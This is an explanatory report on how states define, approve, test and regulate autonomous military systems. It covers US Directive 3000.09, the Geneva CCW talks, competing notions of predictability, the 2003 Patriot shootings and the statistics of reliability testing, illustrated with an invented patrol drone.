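# Security and reliability standards for autonomous military systems, and how states put them into practice

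## Autonomous military systems and how a state approves them

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out a military task without a person directing each step. These systems range from unarmed cargo vehicles and scouting aircraft to weapons that find and attack targets, and some predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. The Harpy, a decades-old drone from Israel Aerospace Industries, circles over a region for up to nine hours, searching for radio emissions that match its stored library of enemy radars. When it finds a match, it homes in on the source and attacks. The manufacturer openly acknowledges that the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

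The evidence for more recent cases is thinner. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two from the war in Ukraine in the summer of 2026. In June a report claimed, largely on the word of a drone developer, that ten Ukrainian drones had identified and attacked Russian soldiers on their own after losing their communications link. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself because it carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna.

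### Autonomy as a property of functions

Calling a function autonomous is usually more exact than calling a whole machine autonomous. An armed drone has to navigate, identify the objects around it, select a target and engage (attack) it. A person or software can perform each of these functions. A drone that flies itself home after losing its radio link is autonomous in navigation but may have no autonomy in attack. CSIS gives the example of a Pentagon official who in 2020 wanted future hypersonic missiles to use autonomy and AI to optimise their flight. That use of autonomy was irrelevant to the US rules for autonomous weapons, which concern only selecting and engaging targets.

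The example from here on is an invented patrol drone, a small armed aircraft with a camera. A commander marks an area on a map and sets a period of time, such as one valley for two hours. As the drone searches, image-recognition software (a classifier) sorts what the camera picks up into armoured vehicles and everything else. Within that area and period, the drone may attack anything the classifier labels an armoured vehicle, without anyone approving the individual strike.

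### Three degrees of human control, and two definitions

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), from the US Department of Defense, gives the most detailed public definitions. The department, since rebranded the Department of War, first issued the directive in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that needs no permission to engage, but whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still track those targets, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact.

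The patrol drone as described is autonomous. Adding a video link and an abort button makes it operator-supervised, but it is still autonomous. If it has to send each picture back and wait for the operator to decide, it is semi-autonomous. All three versions could use the same airframe, camera and classifier.

The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. A commander who sends the patrol drone after "armoured vehicles" has therefore named only a class, and the drone selects the individual targets.

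These definitions do not forbid autonomous weapons, though some senior officers have believed otherwise. CSIS quotes a US colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. No such requirement existed then, and the 2023 text did not add one. The department does require a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

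There is no internationally agreed definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. The closest is a provisional characterisation drafted in Geneva, where states discuss the subject under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It appears in the 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft kept by the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS). The characterisation covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in the execution of those tasks. Under the first two of its three notes, a system is still covered if a human has set the parameters of the target or if its use happens not to kill anyone. The third allows for later changes to the wording or the exclusion of certain types of system.

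The American and Geneva wordings are similar, but they can classify an ordinary homing missile differently. Suppose an operator learns that a particular column of enemy tanks is behind a ridge and fires a missile at it. The missile flies most of the way with its seeker off, then switches it on near the column, finds a tank and hits it. The US directive treats this as a semi-autonomous weapon because the operator selected a specific target group. It lists such "lock-on-after-launch" munitions by name, provided that the procedures for firing them make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. Under the Geneva wording, the missile itself has identified a vehicle, selected it from among several and engaged it, and the operator's choice of column looks much like setting parameters. A state could answer that choosing the column was the selection, and the draft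 does not settle the point. Until it does, two governments could both promise restraint over "autonomous weapons" and mean different weapons.

### Unarmed systems

The Department of Defense's directive does not cover unarmed platforms, mines or autonomous cyber capabilities. If the patrol drone carried no weapon and instead radioed the coordinates of armoured vehicles to an artillery battery, the directive would no longer apply to it. The battery could still shell a bus if the drone's classifier mistook it for a troop carrier.

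CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) addresses this gap as it applies to software. It argues that the programs that fuse sensor feeds, select targets and determine when to strike amount to a weapon system in their own right, and that the definition should change to include them. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) also supports updating the US definitions, but not rewriting them entirely. However the law defines a weapon, an unarmed machine that supplies data to one can pass on its errors, so the need for reliability and security extends beyond weapons themselves.

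### Programmed rules and learned components

The Harpy compares a signal with a list. People wrote the list and the matching rule, and an engineer can read both. Part of the patrol drone works the same way. A few lines of code block the weapon whenever the drone is outside its area or past its time limit, and a reviewer can check those lines against the specification.

Developers make the classifier differently, by gathering a large set of pictures with labels such as "armoured vehicle", "lorry" and "barn" and running a learning algorithm, which adjusts many numbers until the output agrees with the labels as often as possible. The finished set of numbers is the model, and no line in it defines an armoured vehicle. A programmer can correct a written rule by editing it, but to correct a classifier, developers add pictures and train it again, and the new version may behave differently on scenes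 the old one handled correctly. Testers therefore learn what a classifier does mostly by trying it.

Most learned systems are static, meaning they stop learning before they are used. Homeland Security Newswire contrasts them with continual learning systems, which keep updating from new data after deployment. Earlier test results may therefore no longer describe the weapon in the field, and an enemy could deliberately feed it misleading data. The outlet does not claim that the drones in Ukraine learned this way. The patrol drone's classifier is static and changes only when the developers install a new version.

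Autonomy and machine learning are thus separate. The Harpy is autonomous but does not use machine learning, and a fighter aircraft might use a learned model to sharpen one of its sensors while the pilot selects every target. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that a US official made the same point when the directive came out, saying that not every autonomous weapon system will incorporate AI. Usage of the term also varies between countries. CSIS observes that Russian manufacturers routinely apply the label "AI" to robotic systems that involve no machine learning, so their marketing is poor evidence of what technology a system uses.

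### From requirement to software update

Before a weapon reaches troops, it passes through a series of checks, and at most of them a named official has to sign or answer for the result. The offices that carry out these checks differ from country to country, but the American sequence is convenient to follow because the Department of Defense has published who does what.

The process begins when commanders in the field report a need. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, assesses this requirement, including the performance figures the system has to reach. For the patrol drone, these might be the share of armoured vehicles it must find and the number of lorries it is allowed to mistake for them. One of the services, here the Army, takes on the project.

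Because the patrol drone is autonomous and can carry out attacks, the Army needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before formal development begins. At this stage, the officials base their decisions on a design, a test plan and a preliminary legal opinion. Certain defensive weapons are exempt from this requirement.

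Design and testing then overlap. Engineers verify that the drone meets its specification and validate that the specification meets the real need. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental tests, which are meant to find faults while there is still time to fix them. Operational tests put the drone in realistic conditions against an opposing side that uses countermeasures. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plan and judges the results for major programmes and others under the Director's oversight.

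Safety review and legal review are separate. In the safety review, engineers list the ways the drone could cause unintended harm, such as a weapon dropping during take-off, and rank them by severity and likelihood. They follow a military standard, MIL-STD-882E, and the civilian head of the service is responsible for the work. The legal review determines whether the law permits the weapon at all. The service arranges this review, and the department's General Counsel coordinates it. A drone could be harmless to its own crew and still fail the legal review. The two reviews also follow separate timetables. For example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change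 creates new risk, while lawyers should finish within ten days of receiving the information they need.

Fielding, the release of the weapon for operational use, requires a second round of signatures. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman sign again, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment signs in place of the research chief. The Army certifies that it has trained the operators. The regional commander who receives the drone must then use it within the limits of its approval.

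Developers may keep changing a weapon's software after it is approved. In 2022 CSIS asked whether every retraining of a model would require a new senior review, and warned that this could turn a formidable barrier into an insurmountable one. It suggested approving the retraining process itself, much as car regulators do with software updates. The 2023 directive partly answers the question by requiring a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. Lesser changes still go through testing to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. What counts as substantial remains a matter of judgement. If the developers retrain the patrol drone's classifier on pictures of snow, one reviewer may see a routine update and another a new operating environment. MeriTalk's *Pentagon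 CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires a person to review and approve any changes an AI tool has written to safety-critical code.

The whole sequence may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, according to CSIS, but no new version seems to have come out by early December. Hegseth has also started Project Agincourt, which should result in a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders want to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems the forces buy in quantity.

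### Four kinds of document

The rules behind these steps come in four kinds, which bind different actors. Treaty law binds the states that have accepted it. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and the CCW's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). In November 2026 they gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left its legal nature open (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The rolling text is still a draft.

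National policy, such as Directive 3000.09, binds a government's own departments, and the government can change it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the directive's senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, a power that no official has over a treaty. A technical standard such as MIL-STD-882E sets out how engineers should do a piece of work, and it binds them when a policy or contract requires it.

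In 2021 the Pentagon circulated six tenets of responsible AI as guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, published what it had learned from officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Officials on four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole department. The director of the review called the tenets "a memo" and "not a department instruction" in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

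### Reliability, safety, security and predictability

Officials at each of these steps rely on four words that ordinary speech treats as near neighbours:

- Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses.
- Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of unintended harm, whether or not the system does its job.
- Security is the ability of a system to keep working as intended when someone deliberately interferes with it.
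- Predictability is the degree to which the people responsible for a system can say in advance what it will do and with what effects.

A patrol drone that never fires may be safe, but it is useless. One that finds its targets on every clear day may lose them all once the enemy puts up painted decoys. A reliability figure from trials without an enemy would not reflect this security weakness.

The Department of Defense requires reliability tests before fielding, but its glossary defines neither reliability nor predictability. It defines failure very broadly, to include coding errors, operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A cracked lens and enemy deception can therefore both cause a "failure" of the patrol drone, although engineers need different tests to prevent each.

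## What predictable, non-random operation means

A government that wants predictable autonomous weapons might demand that they operate in a "non-random" way. "Non-random" can refer to at least four properties, and a weapon can have some of them without the others.

### Four readings of "non-random"

A system is deterministic if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. Engineers can test a patrol drone's software for this by recording all its sensor data on one flight, running the recording through the software twice from the same starting state, and comparing the outputs.

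Statistical regularity means that overall results are stable across many uses, though any single result may vary. Over hundreds of flights in similar conditions, for example, the share of armoured vehicles that the drone finds settles near one figure.

Foreseeability by the operator is how well the person who launches the weapon can predict what it will do. An engineer with a week to study the code may foresee behavior that a lieutenant with five minutes cannot.

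Bounded effects are consequences that stay within known limits whatever the weapon does. For example, a patrol drone with two missiles can strike at most twice. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out that a machine's hardware and software fix the range of actions it can take, so its unpredictability is always limited.

Most programs that imitate the throw of a die are deterministic. If a user starts one twice from the same number, called the seed, it produces the same sequence both times. Over a long run each face turns up about equally often, and a seven never appears. But someone who does not have the seed cannot predict the next throw. Such a program is therefore "non-random" in three of the four senses, although its purpose is to imitate chance.

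Access to the code does not always help either. Blanchard and colleagues cite the mathematician Henry Rice, who proved in the 1950s that no general procedure can determine how every program will behave. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, and may well be able to do so for a few lines of code that keep a drone inside its area. For a large classifier, often the only way to learn the output is to run the software on the input, and input from the battlefield is available only during the mission.

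### Technical predictability, operational predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines three terms that separate some of these ideas. "Technical predictability" is how consistently a system performs compared with its tests or earlier uses. "Operational predictability" is how well people can anticipate its individual actions on a mission. "Understandability" is how well people can grasp why it acts as it does.

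If the patrol drone found 95 per cent of armoured vehicles in trials and does the same in the field, it is technically predictable. Its operator still cannot say which vehicle it will attack or at what minute, because nobody knows exactly what is in the valley, which is largely why a drone is sent there. If no one can explain why the classifier labelled a particular lorry an armoured vehicle, that output is not understandable.

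The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, draws different distinctions. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) separates reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). It also distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing the process by which the system works, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome. The narrow sense is closer to UNIDIR's understandability than to its technical predictability. A classifier that scores the same in every trial for reasons nobody can reconstruct is therefore technically predictable in UNIDIR's terms but unpredictable in the ICRC's narrow sense.

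Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) note in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that predictability and understandability both depend on the environment and on people's capacity to understand the system. The patrol drone may be quite predictable to a trained crew over open desert and much less so to a new crew over a market town. Testers therefore cannot measure either property once for all users, and a certificate of predictability would have to name the users and operating conditions it covers.

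### Where variation comes from

Developers add some of the variation deliberately. For example, a route planner may draw a random number to choose between two equally good paths, a technique called sampling. If the developers record the random seed, they can repeat the run exactly.

Rounding and timing add unintended variation. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. With three significant digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. The processors that run classifiers often split long sums among parallel units, which may finish in a different order each time. The resulting change in score is usually tiny, but it matters when the score is close to the threshold for an attack. A busy processor may also skip a camera frame on one run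 and process it on the next.

Strictly deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, but sensor noise makes this less useful than it sounds, because in the field the software almost never receives the same input twice. Two pictures of the same parked lorry, taken a fraction of a second apart, differ slightly because of vibration, changing light and heat in the sensor.

A weapon that learns during use can also be strictly deterministic, because the definition requires the same output only when both the input and the internal state are the same. Each update changes that state, so earlier test results may no longer apply. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) warns in particular about changes after an attack has begun, which could lead the weapon to apply force in circumstances its user did not foresee.

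Systems working together can behave in ways that none of them does alone. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions, within one system or between systems, can create feedback loops, and they consider these more likely where machine learning is involved. Suppose two patrol drones exchange reports, and each raises its score for an object when the other reports it. The first drone gives a covered lorry a score below the attack threshold and reports it. That report raises the second drone's score, and the second drone's report raises the first's, until both scores cross the threshold even though neither camera has picked up anything new. Every step is deterministic, but testing one drone at a time would miss the fault.

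Even without any of these effects, an autonomous weapon responds to surroundings that its user does not control. The ICRC therefore considers all autonomous systems unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense. Removing all randomness from the software would not change that, but limits on the task, environment, duration and area make the consequences more predictable.

### Determinism and foreseeable effects in three cases

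Suppose that the patrol drone attacks any object that its deterministic classifier scores at 0.90 or more. The classifier gives a certain lorry 0.62, but when a strip of shadow falls across the bonnet, the score jumps to 0.93. Engineers who replay the same picture will always get 0.93, but the operator could not have foreseen the jump, since a person would hardly notice the shadow. An enemy can also create such changes deliberately. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) examines this threat. Determinism lets investigators reproduce the error and check a correction afterwards, but it is not sufficient for predictable operation because it does not make the error foreseeable.

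Determinism is also not necessary for predictable operation. A drone could search a valley along a route chosen by a physical source of randomness, with no seed, so that nobody could repeat the flight. In a simplified model, the valley has 100 squares and the drone searches one each minute, picking every square with equal chance. The chance that it misses a given square for two hours is 0.99 to the power of 120, or about 30 per cent. Its commander cannot say which squares it will search but can expect it to cover roughly 70 of them. If the valley contains only enemy armour, and the drone can neither leave it nor fly for longer than two hours, the commander can foresee the kind of effects well enough without foreseeing the path.

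This works only if every possible path is acceptable. If ambulances use the valley road for ten minutes in the afternoon, the commander needs to know whether the drone will be over the road then. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argues that mobility makes it harder for an operator to predict where and when an attack will take place, and that rules should therefore limit both area and duration. For a drone that flies a random path, those limits restrict where and when it can fly, as a fixed flight plan otherwise would.

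In the third case, testers know the weapon's failure rate, say one strike in 200 on the wrong object. Over 1,000 similar strikes, a commander should expect about five errors, but nobody can predict which strikes will go wrong. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, calls failures of this kind inevitable yet impossible to anticipate. Spazian and colleagues write that it may not be possible to hold people responsible for a harm they could not specifically anticipate, but that the fact that all autonomous systems fail is itself a reason to anticipate harm. A requirement for foreseeable effects has to accept some uncertainty about the individual strike, or it would exclude practically every weapon. It can still limit how often errors happen and how much damage each one can do.

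### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot, an American air defence system, sorts radar tracks by rules that engineers wrote. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base and killed both crew members. A board of inquiry, whose findings the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the descending Tornado's flight path matched the software's profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery requested an electronic identification code and received no reply, probably because the aircraft's identification equipment had failed. The screen then showed the Tornado as a missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

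The software's rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, though they could have been limited to the threat expected from Iraq, and they were broad enough to match a friendly jet coming in to land. The inquiry did not describe the software as acting at random. In verification and validation terms, software can meet its specification even when the specification does not meet the real need.

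The Patriot crew launched the missile themselves, so the engagement was not autonomous. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course.

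On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. A US Central Command investigation found that operators had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a summary published in 2005. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and criticised the identification equipment and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. At an error rate of one in a million, three million such observations would still produce about three mistakes.

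Engineers could, at least in principle, have run the approach routes of nearby air bases through the Patriot's software to find which friendly flight paths it would classify as a missile's when the identification equipment was not working. This would have been more useful than proof that the software was deterministic, which would not have saved either aircraft.

### The argument for prohibiting unpredictable weapons

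In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit certain types of autonomous weapon and strictly regulate the rest, as ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* records. It wanted states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons expressly, and also the use of autonomous weapons to target people. Its 2025 paper supplies the legal reasoning against unpredictable weapons, which runs roughly as follows:

1. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. These are weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.
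2. People have to judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon they must do so before activation, because nobody intervenes between activation and strike.
3. To direct a weapon or limit its effects, they must be able to anticipate what it will do.
4. Some autonomous weapons make this impossible because they work in opaque ways, change through learning during an attack, or form complex swarms that show emergent behaviour (behaviour of the group that no single member's program contains).
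5. Such weapons are therefore indiscriminate by nature, and a treaty should prohibit them expressly.

The ICRC compares using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain to "blind firing". For complex swarms, it does not consider a probability distribution an adequate substitute, because it finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects from one.

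The third premise is more plausible if it requires a person to anticipate what kind of object a weapon will strike and roughly where, rather than the specific target. According to ICRC (2026), the user of any autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. If the law required that knowledge, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. It describes existing systems that shoot down incoming missiles around ships and bases, mostly with a person supervising and few or no civilians nearby. The operators of these systems cannot name the next target either, but they do have the more general knowledge of its type and rough location.

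The fourth premise is harder to apply, because the ICRC refers to a user's ability to "understand, predict or explain" the output, which leaves unclear whether the user must be able to explain it or only predict it. If explanation is required, the patrol drone's classifier probably fails, as would most similar image-recognition software. If good prediction is enough, the drone might pass within narrow operating conditions, even though nobody can explain its individual outputs. The ICRC has a good reason to want explanation as well, because testers who do not know why a classifier succeeds have little basis for predicting what it will do with a scene unlike any they have tried. For example, a classifier might have learned to recognise the muddy tracks behind tanks in its training pictures, and then miss a tank on a paved road. This is a reason to distrust predictions outside the tested conditions,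 but it does not show that prediction within them is impossible.

In 2021 the ICRC proposed prohibiting weapons "designed or used" so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. The 2025 version mentions only design, and the paper covers misuse of an otherwise lawful weapon under the separate rule against indiscriminate attacks. A patrol drone approved for desert use but flown over a town would fall under the 2021 wording, but perhaps not under the 2025 wording.

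### Soldiers, shells and random routes

Critics of a predictability requirement can reply that war has always involved variation, and that it would be odd to prohibit a machine that varies less than the people it replaces. Shells from the same gun land in different places, and tired or frightened soldiers misidentify targets. Supporters of autonomous weapons add that fear and anger do not affect software.

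The comparison with artillery is weaker than it looks. A gunner chooses the target, time and place, and is mostly unsure about how far from the chosen point the shell will land, which firing tables describe well. The patrol drone's operator is also unsure which object the drone will attack, because a misidentification can send a missile to any lorry in the valley.

Soldiers' mistakes are at least partly independent of one another. Corvinák's *Lethal Autonomy* (2025) points out that mass-produced weapons share virtually identical hardware and software, so an error can occur across the whole system. Suppose 100 soldiers each have a one-in-100 chance per day of mistaking a certain lorry for a troop carrier, and each errs independently. On average, one of them makes the mistake each day, and there is almost no chance that all of them do. Suppose instead that 100 drones share a classifier that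 makes the mistake only in a certain light, which occurs one day in 100. The average number of errors per day is the same, but all 100 drones make the mistake on the same day. A fair comparison between people and machines would have to cover how errors cluster as well as their average number. It might still favour the machine for some tasks, which the ICRC's argument does not rule out.

Another objection is that unpredictable movement can protect a weapon. The *Responsible AI Symposium*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, discusses the Hunter 2-S, a drone swarm made by Halcon. If individual drones behave unpredictably, the swarm can be harder to defend against and more reliable in reaching its overall objective. A strict requirement for non-random operation would remove this advantage and probably make the drones easier to shoot down.

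A commander can predict a drone's effects even when an enemy cannot predict its path, as the random patrol route showed. Randomness is easiest to defend when it affects only movement. If it also influences which objects the swarm attacks, or how many, the ICRC's concern applies again. Testers could check for this by running the same scene many times with different random draws and comparing the kinds of object the swarm attacks.

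Blanchard and colleagues object to the form of the prohibition. They argue that predictability is a spectrum, so it is hard to draw a line between predictable and unpredictable weapons, and that a highly unpredictable system with negligible impact might be acceptable. They would assess predictability alongside other risks, according to the likelihood and severity of harm. But the ICRC's use of "sufficiently" already allows for degrees, and a law can set a threshold on a spectrum, as speed limits do. The risk-based approach also needs a threshold, and Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which international community should set the acceptable level of risk.

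### A requirement that testers could check

IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, offers a useful starting point. For a weapon, it takes predictability to mean that the anticipated behaviour occurs, with the intended result, within the task limits of the design. This leaves open who has to do the anticipating and how often they may be wrong. A fuller version could read:

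An autonomous weapon operates predictably if, for a specific version and stated operating conditions, trained operators can say before launch what kinds of object it may strike, where, during what period, and how many times at most. Trials must also show that strikes outside those limits occur no more often than an agreed rate.

For the patrol drone, testers would first try to make it leave its area, exceed its time limit or fire more often than permitted, including after a component has failed. They would then give operators the information available before a real mission and ask them to write down what the drone will and will not attack in a series of scenes they have not encountered before. Finally, the testers would run the trials and compare the results with the operators' predictions. An attack on a lorry that the operators expected the drone to ignore would count against the system,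 even if the drone did the same thing every time the trial was repeated.

The choice of scenes matters as much as their number. After the Patriot shootings, one obvious choice is friendly and civilian traffic that resembles a target, with and without working identification equipment. If the army plans to fly twenty drones together, some trials need twenty drones. If the software learns during a mission, the agreed rate no longer applies unless the testers have found a way to cover the changed versions too.

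The random-route drone could pass such a test, and the deterministic drone that mistakes a shaded lorry for a tank could fail it. Governments would still have to choose the agreed rate. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's 2020 study, noted that it was unclear how anyone could measure and enforce suitable thresholds. The forecasts also cover only situations the testers thought to stage. In other situations, the commander has to rely on the limits on area, time and ammunition, so these should be tight enough to keep the harm tolerable even when the classifier is wrong.

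## Reliability as a measured failure rate

The "agreed rate" in such a requirement is a reliability figure. To state one, an army has to specify the required function, the conditions, and the time or number of uses, following the definition given earlier. For the patrol drone, the army might write that on a two-hour daytime flight over open desert in clear air, the drone launches missiles only at armoured vehicles. If the drone breaks that rule on one flight in 200, its reliability for that function is 0.995 per flight.

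The failure rate changes if any part of its definition changes. Suppose a drone's classifier mistakes one civilian object in 1,000 for an armoured vehicle, and the mistakes are independent. A flight that passes ten civilian objects then has about a 1 per cent chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.999^10). With the same software, a flight along the edge of a town that passes 200 civilian objects has an 18 per cent chance. The drone's other functions, such as finding armoured vehicles and returning to base, each need their own rate, because a single combined figure would count a missed tank and a struck bus as equal failures.

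Reliability engineering developed around parts that wear out, which software does not. Butler and Finelli (1993) observe in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is, strictly, either correct or incorrect against its specification. It has a failure probability only because its inputs arrive from the outside world more or less at random and some of them trigger the fault, so even a fully deterministic classifier can have a failure rate.

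Removing every programming error would not bring that rate to zero. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) defines reliability as the probability that a system plans and carries out a successful response to each request before a deadline. The paper notes that planning software, by its nature, can fail even when it has no bugs. Similarly, the patrol drone's classifier can label a bus an armoured vehicle even when its code has no errors.

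### Accuracy, false alarms and safety

Developers often report a classifier's accuracy, which is the share of pictures in a test set that it labels correctly. This figure covers only pictures the developers chose, and labelling is only one step in a mission. A useless program can also have high accuracy. If one object in 100 is an armoured vehicle and the rest are civilian, a program that labels everything "civilian" is 99 per cent accurate but never finds a target.

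Test results for a classifier that identifies armoured vehicles are more informative when they give both how often it detects a real one and how often it raises a false alarm over something else. Suppose it detects 99 per cent of armoured vehicles and raises a false alarm over 1 per cent of other objects. In an area with 10,000 objects, 100 of them armoured vehicles, it would correctly flag 99 vehicles and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900 objects, so half of its alarms would be false.

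This is the base-rate effect. The share of alarms that are wrong depends on how common the targets are, as the same classifier shows in three areas with 10,000 objects each:

| Armoured vehicles among the objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

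If half the pictures in the developers' test set show armoured vehicles, only 1 per cent of the alarms in the test will be wrong. The developers can report that result honestly, but a much larger share of alarms will be wrong when a commander sends the drone over ordinary traffic, where armoured vehicles are rarer. If one object in 100 is a target, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 for 99 per cent of alarms to be right. The operating conditions for the weapon should therefore state what mix of objects it will meet.

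Reliability also differs from safety. A drone performs its required function when it destroys an armoured vehicle parked beside a clinic, even if the blast kills patients. If its battery fails before take-off on every cold morning, the drone is unreliable, although these failures harm nobody.

### How many flights are enough

Suppose an army wants to show that its drone attacks the wrong object on fewer than one flight in 100. A hundred flights without a failure are not enough to show this, because a drone that fails on one flight in 100, on average, has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 flights without a failure (0.99^100 is about 0.37).

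The army can calculate how many flights would make such luck unlikely. Let p be the failure probability it wants to rule out. A drone that fails with probability p completes one trial successfully with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If the army wants confidence C, it needs this chance of a lucky pass to be no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of failure-free trials:

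n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 per cent confidence and a failure probability of 1 in 100, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, so the army needs 299 flights. For 1 in 1,000 it needs 2,995. At this confidence level, the number of flights needed is roughly three divided by the failure probability, p.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a drone whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that a drone that passed is good enough, which also depends on how good the drone was likely to be before the test.

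The confidence level is a policy choice with a large effect on the cost of testing. Showing that a system fails on no more than 1 in 100 flights takes 69 failure-free flights at 50 per cent confidence and 459 at 99 per cent. A government that announces a failure rate without a confidence level has therefore left out much of the requirement. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a RAND Corporation study, notes that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for vehicle components.

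A no-failure rule also rejects many good drones. A drone that fails once in 200 flights has half the failure rate the army allows, but only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. The army could allow one failure instead. The chance of a lucky pass would then be (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one. For p = 1 in 100, this first falls below 5 per cent at 473 flights. The better drone's chance of passing rises to about 32 per cent, and allowing more failures over a longer test would raise it further.

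Testers have to choose between these plans before they begin. Suppose they plan for 299 clean flights, see one failure, and then decide to continue to 473. A drone that fails once in 100 flights now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) applies the same reasoning to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard with a similar no-failure rule. If hazardous behaviour occurs during the test, developers cannot extend that test and may have to modify the vehicle and start a new one.

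Repeating the test after each modification can also mislead. If the modifications leave the real failure rate at 1 in 100, developers who make ten attempts at 299 flights without a failure have about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. A reviewer should therefore ask how many tests came before the successful one.

### What war and updates do to the numbers

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, the test conditions match those of real use, and the software stays the same. Testers can roughly meet these requirements in peacetime, but maintaining them in war is much harder.

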